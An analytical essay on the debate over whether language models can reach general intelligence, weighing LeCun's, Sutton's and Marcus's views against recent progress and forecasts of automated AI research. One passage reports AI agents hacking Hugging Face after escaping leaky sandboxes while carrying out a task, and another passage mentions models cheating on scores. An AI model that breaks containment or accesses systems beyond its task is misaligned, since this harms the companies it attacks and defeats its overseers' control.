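The calculation is hard to reconcile with the complaint that models need far more data than people. If raw bytes of eyesight count, a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the model, and a 17-year-old who learns to drive in a few hours has already taken in about 490 terabytes. The comparison with text is meaningless unless those bytes count. The leading companies also train their models on pictures, not just text.

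LeCun made a better argument in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because both involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. When a glass tips over, for example, nobody can predict where each drop will land, but a child knows that the table will get wet. LeCun wants a world model to predict only general outcomes like this, in an abstract summary of the scene, and use those predictions to choose actions. He calls his design a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a September talk to computer-vision researchers, he dismissed predicting individual pixels as a false problem, as 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports.

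This is a good reason to expect a world model to help robots, but it doesn't show that a system built on a language model can't have one. The robot model π0.7 already has a simple one. A fair test would be to train two robots on the same recordings, one using LeCun's design and the other using a vision-language-action model, and compare how well they catch a slipping glass.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

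Sutton has the best argument that an intelligent system must keep learning. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, he and his Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed described what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent's mind, partly because it contains so many other agents, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation. The most useful approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in. A developer can't know all of those parts in advance, so the agent has to learn once it is there.

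For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data, or computer-generated training data, "a big mistake". A program that generates data contains only a small world, and a person has to decide what goes into it. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out how to do this themselves before they could generate the right data. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulation and keep correcting it.

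The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of* also presents the case for synthetic data. Researchers have found that models get worse when synthetic data replaces human writing, but not when developers add it to human writing. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Sutton's objection to synthetic data matters least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. His own examples, other people's minds and the friction in a robot's motors, are close to the kinds of work where language models still struggle.

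But Javed doesn't object to pretraining. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he said. He objects that the model stops learning when people start using it. He accepts Cursor's Tab as an example of continual learning, though an inefficient one because all its users share the same updates. A company that kept updating a language model's weights for each customer would meet his objection. The dispute about the path would then be largely about whether to call the result a new paradigm, as Sutton might, or the next version of the product, as the company might.

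Sutton goes further than Javed. In a July speech in Shanghai, he said that language models have no goals or rewards and can only pass on what people already know (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). RLVR had already made the first claim doubtful, and the second became harder to defend a few months later, when a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Sutton could answer that RLVR is a form of learning from experience, and in the same speech he praised AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems in a similar way. His theory of learning has therefore held up better than his verdict on language models.

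In Sutton's own design, called OaK for "options and knowledge", an agent would set itself smaller problems, learn a skill for solving each one, and plan in large steps by predicting where each skill would lead. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton admitted nobody can build it yet and thought general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. Sutton also called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He thinks a model should answer questions such as whether you would be happy if you took a certain job. LeCun doesn't want to predict every physical detail either, but their plans have little else in common. They agree on what language models lack, but that isn't evidence that either plan will work.

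### Is a language model with tools already a hybrid?

Marcus's alternative is a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI, the older, rule-based kind. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued that AI companies have adopted this approach without saying so. The speaker said that most recent progress has come from the "harness", the ordinary software around a model, including loops, conditions and Python interpreters, and that this harness "is really symbolic AI".

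The argument that language models are the wrong path is partly right. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software that managed its memory. Lean, which checks models' proofs, works entirely by fixed rules. If Marcus is claiming that a bigger network trained on more text would not have been enough, the AI companies' own products support him.

But the harness can't account for most of the progress, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose steeply in the standard setup. Python interpreters are decades old, but models had to learn to use them well.

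The division of work also differs from that in older symbolic AI, where people wrote the rules. A coding agent writes its own program, reads the error message and tries again. Marcus can call this a hybrid, and a defender of language models can call it a skill the models have learned. Either way, the companies built these agents by adding to language models, which counts against the idea that they have to start over.

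### Limits that gave way to training

Patel summarises the optimists' reply in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Language researchers once had a long list of supposedly fundamental problems, and these disappeared when developers put enough computing power into language models. The optimists expect the same to happen to data inefficiency and the lack of continual learning.

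Mathematics is their best example. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, traces how quickly it changed:

- **2023:** models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.
- **2024:** they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition.
- **2025:** they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- **Early 2026:** they solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that nobody had seriously tried.
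- **Autumn 2026:** a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

This record is strong evidence against treating a model's present failures as permanent. It is weaker evidence that the remaining limits will be overcome, because models can't practise most jobs as easily as they can practise mathematics. The success also required reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not just more pretraining. People who said that predicting more text wouldn't be enough were therefore partly right, although the new method improved language models instead of replacing them.

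A model may also not need the missing ability. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. Ord's point still matters to anyone who wants AI to do all of mathematics.

A system can also do harm without learning as people do. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right about the cause. But if language models can break into a company while doing what someone asked, as he says they did, it isn't safe to ignore them,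 even if they will never lead to human-like intelligence.

### Could AI do the research that removes the limits?

A newer argument is that language models do lack important abilities but will help to find the remedy. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that limits such as data inefficiency would then "melt away relatively quickly".

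If automated researchers replaced the language model with a better learner, LeCun and Sutton would be right that AI needed a different approach, but language models would have been the way to reach it.

Patel now makes a similar argument, starting with signs that AI is already speeding up research. METR found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% by August. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

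Patel then argues that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and settling conjectures is only part of that. An AI company mostly wants to know which methods train a better model, and it can measure the results. Many advances also come from combining existing ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because they already had the main parts. This is plausible, but it is much easier to see which parts belong together after someone has combined them.

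The evidence of a speed-up also has weaknesses. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, "with substantial uncertainty". If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. More importantly for the critics' claims, METR measured well-scoped tasks, where the limits had already fallen furthest, so a doubling there can't show that progress on learning a job has doubled.

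Another objection is that somebody has to choose what to measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague aim into a score that a model can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that better methods tend to carry over to other tasks, as the transformer did from translation to images.

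His video-game measure also supports Wu's point. The best models now learn ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than people, but they still fail more than half of long office workflows. A company that had used those games to measure learning might have thought the problem was solved. Choosing a better measure takes judgment, and METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

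Automated researchers could also produce ideas faster than they could test them, because they would have to share a limited supply of chips. And if what models lack is the ability to improve at one firm's work over six months, a realistic test takes six months, however many researchers there are. Simulating the firm would be quicker, but Sutton's objection to small worlds would then apply.

Data may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Patel paid for a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. Most of the data improvements came from filtering and synthetic text, which don't require expertise in other fields. To train models for specialised jobs, companies still depend on outside experts. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), invertedpassion describes a $10 billion industry that hires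 these experts to design realistic exercises and scoring rules. invertedpassion argues that agents are starting to speed up this work too, and that the resulting systems will probably still be much better at some things than others. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect this to lead to a sudden takeoff.

### How Patel and Erdil see it now

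In June 2025 Patel expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning well before one that learned as people do. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He attributed the change to the speed-up inside the companies, AI's success at solving well-scoped mathematics problems, and several months of arguing about it with other people.

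Patel hasn't withdrawn his complaint about learning. Eleven days later he said that the abilities models lack "do in fact impair their productivity", and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he has changed his estimate of how long this limit will last. The estimate now depends on automated research producing a better learner, and no one has yet shown that it can.

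Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He discussed the question with Kokotajlo in Patel's episode of 27 November. Patel said Erdil saw around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo saw more than a 50% chance. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data could keep multiplying their own progress. His median date for full automation is 2040.

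Even so, Erdil expects some of the critics' claims to weaken soon. He predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.
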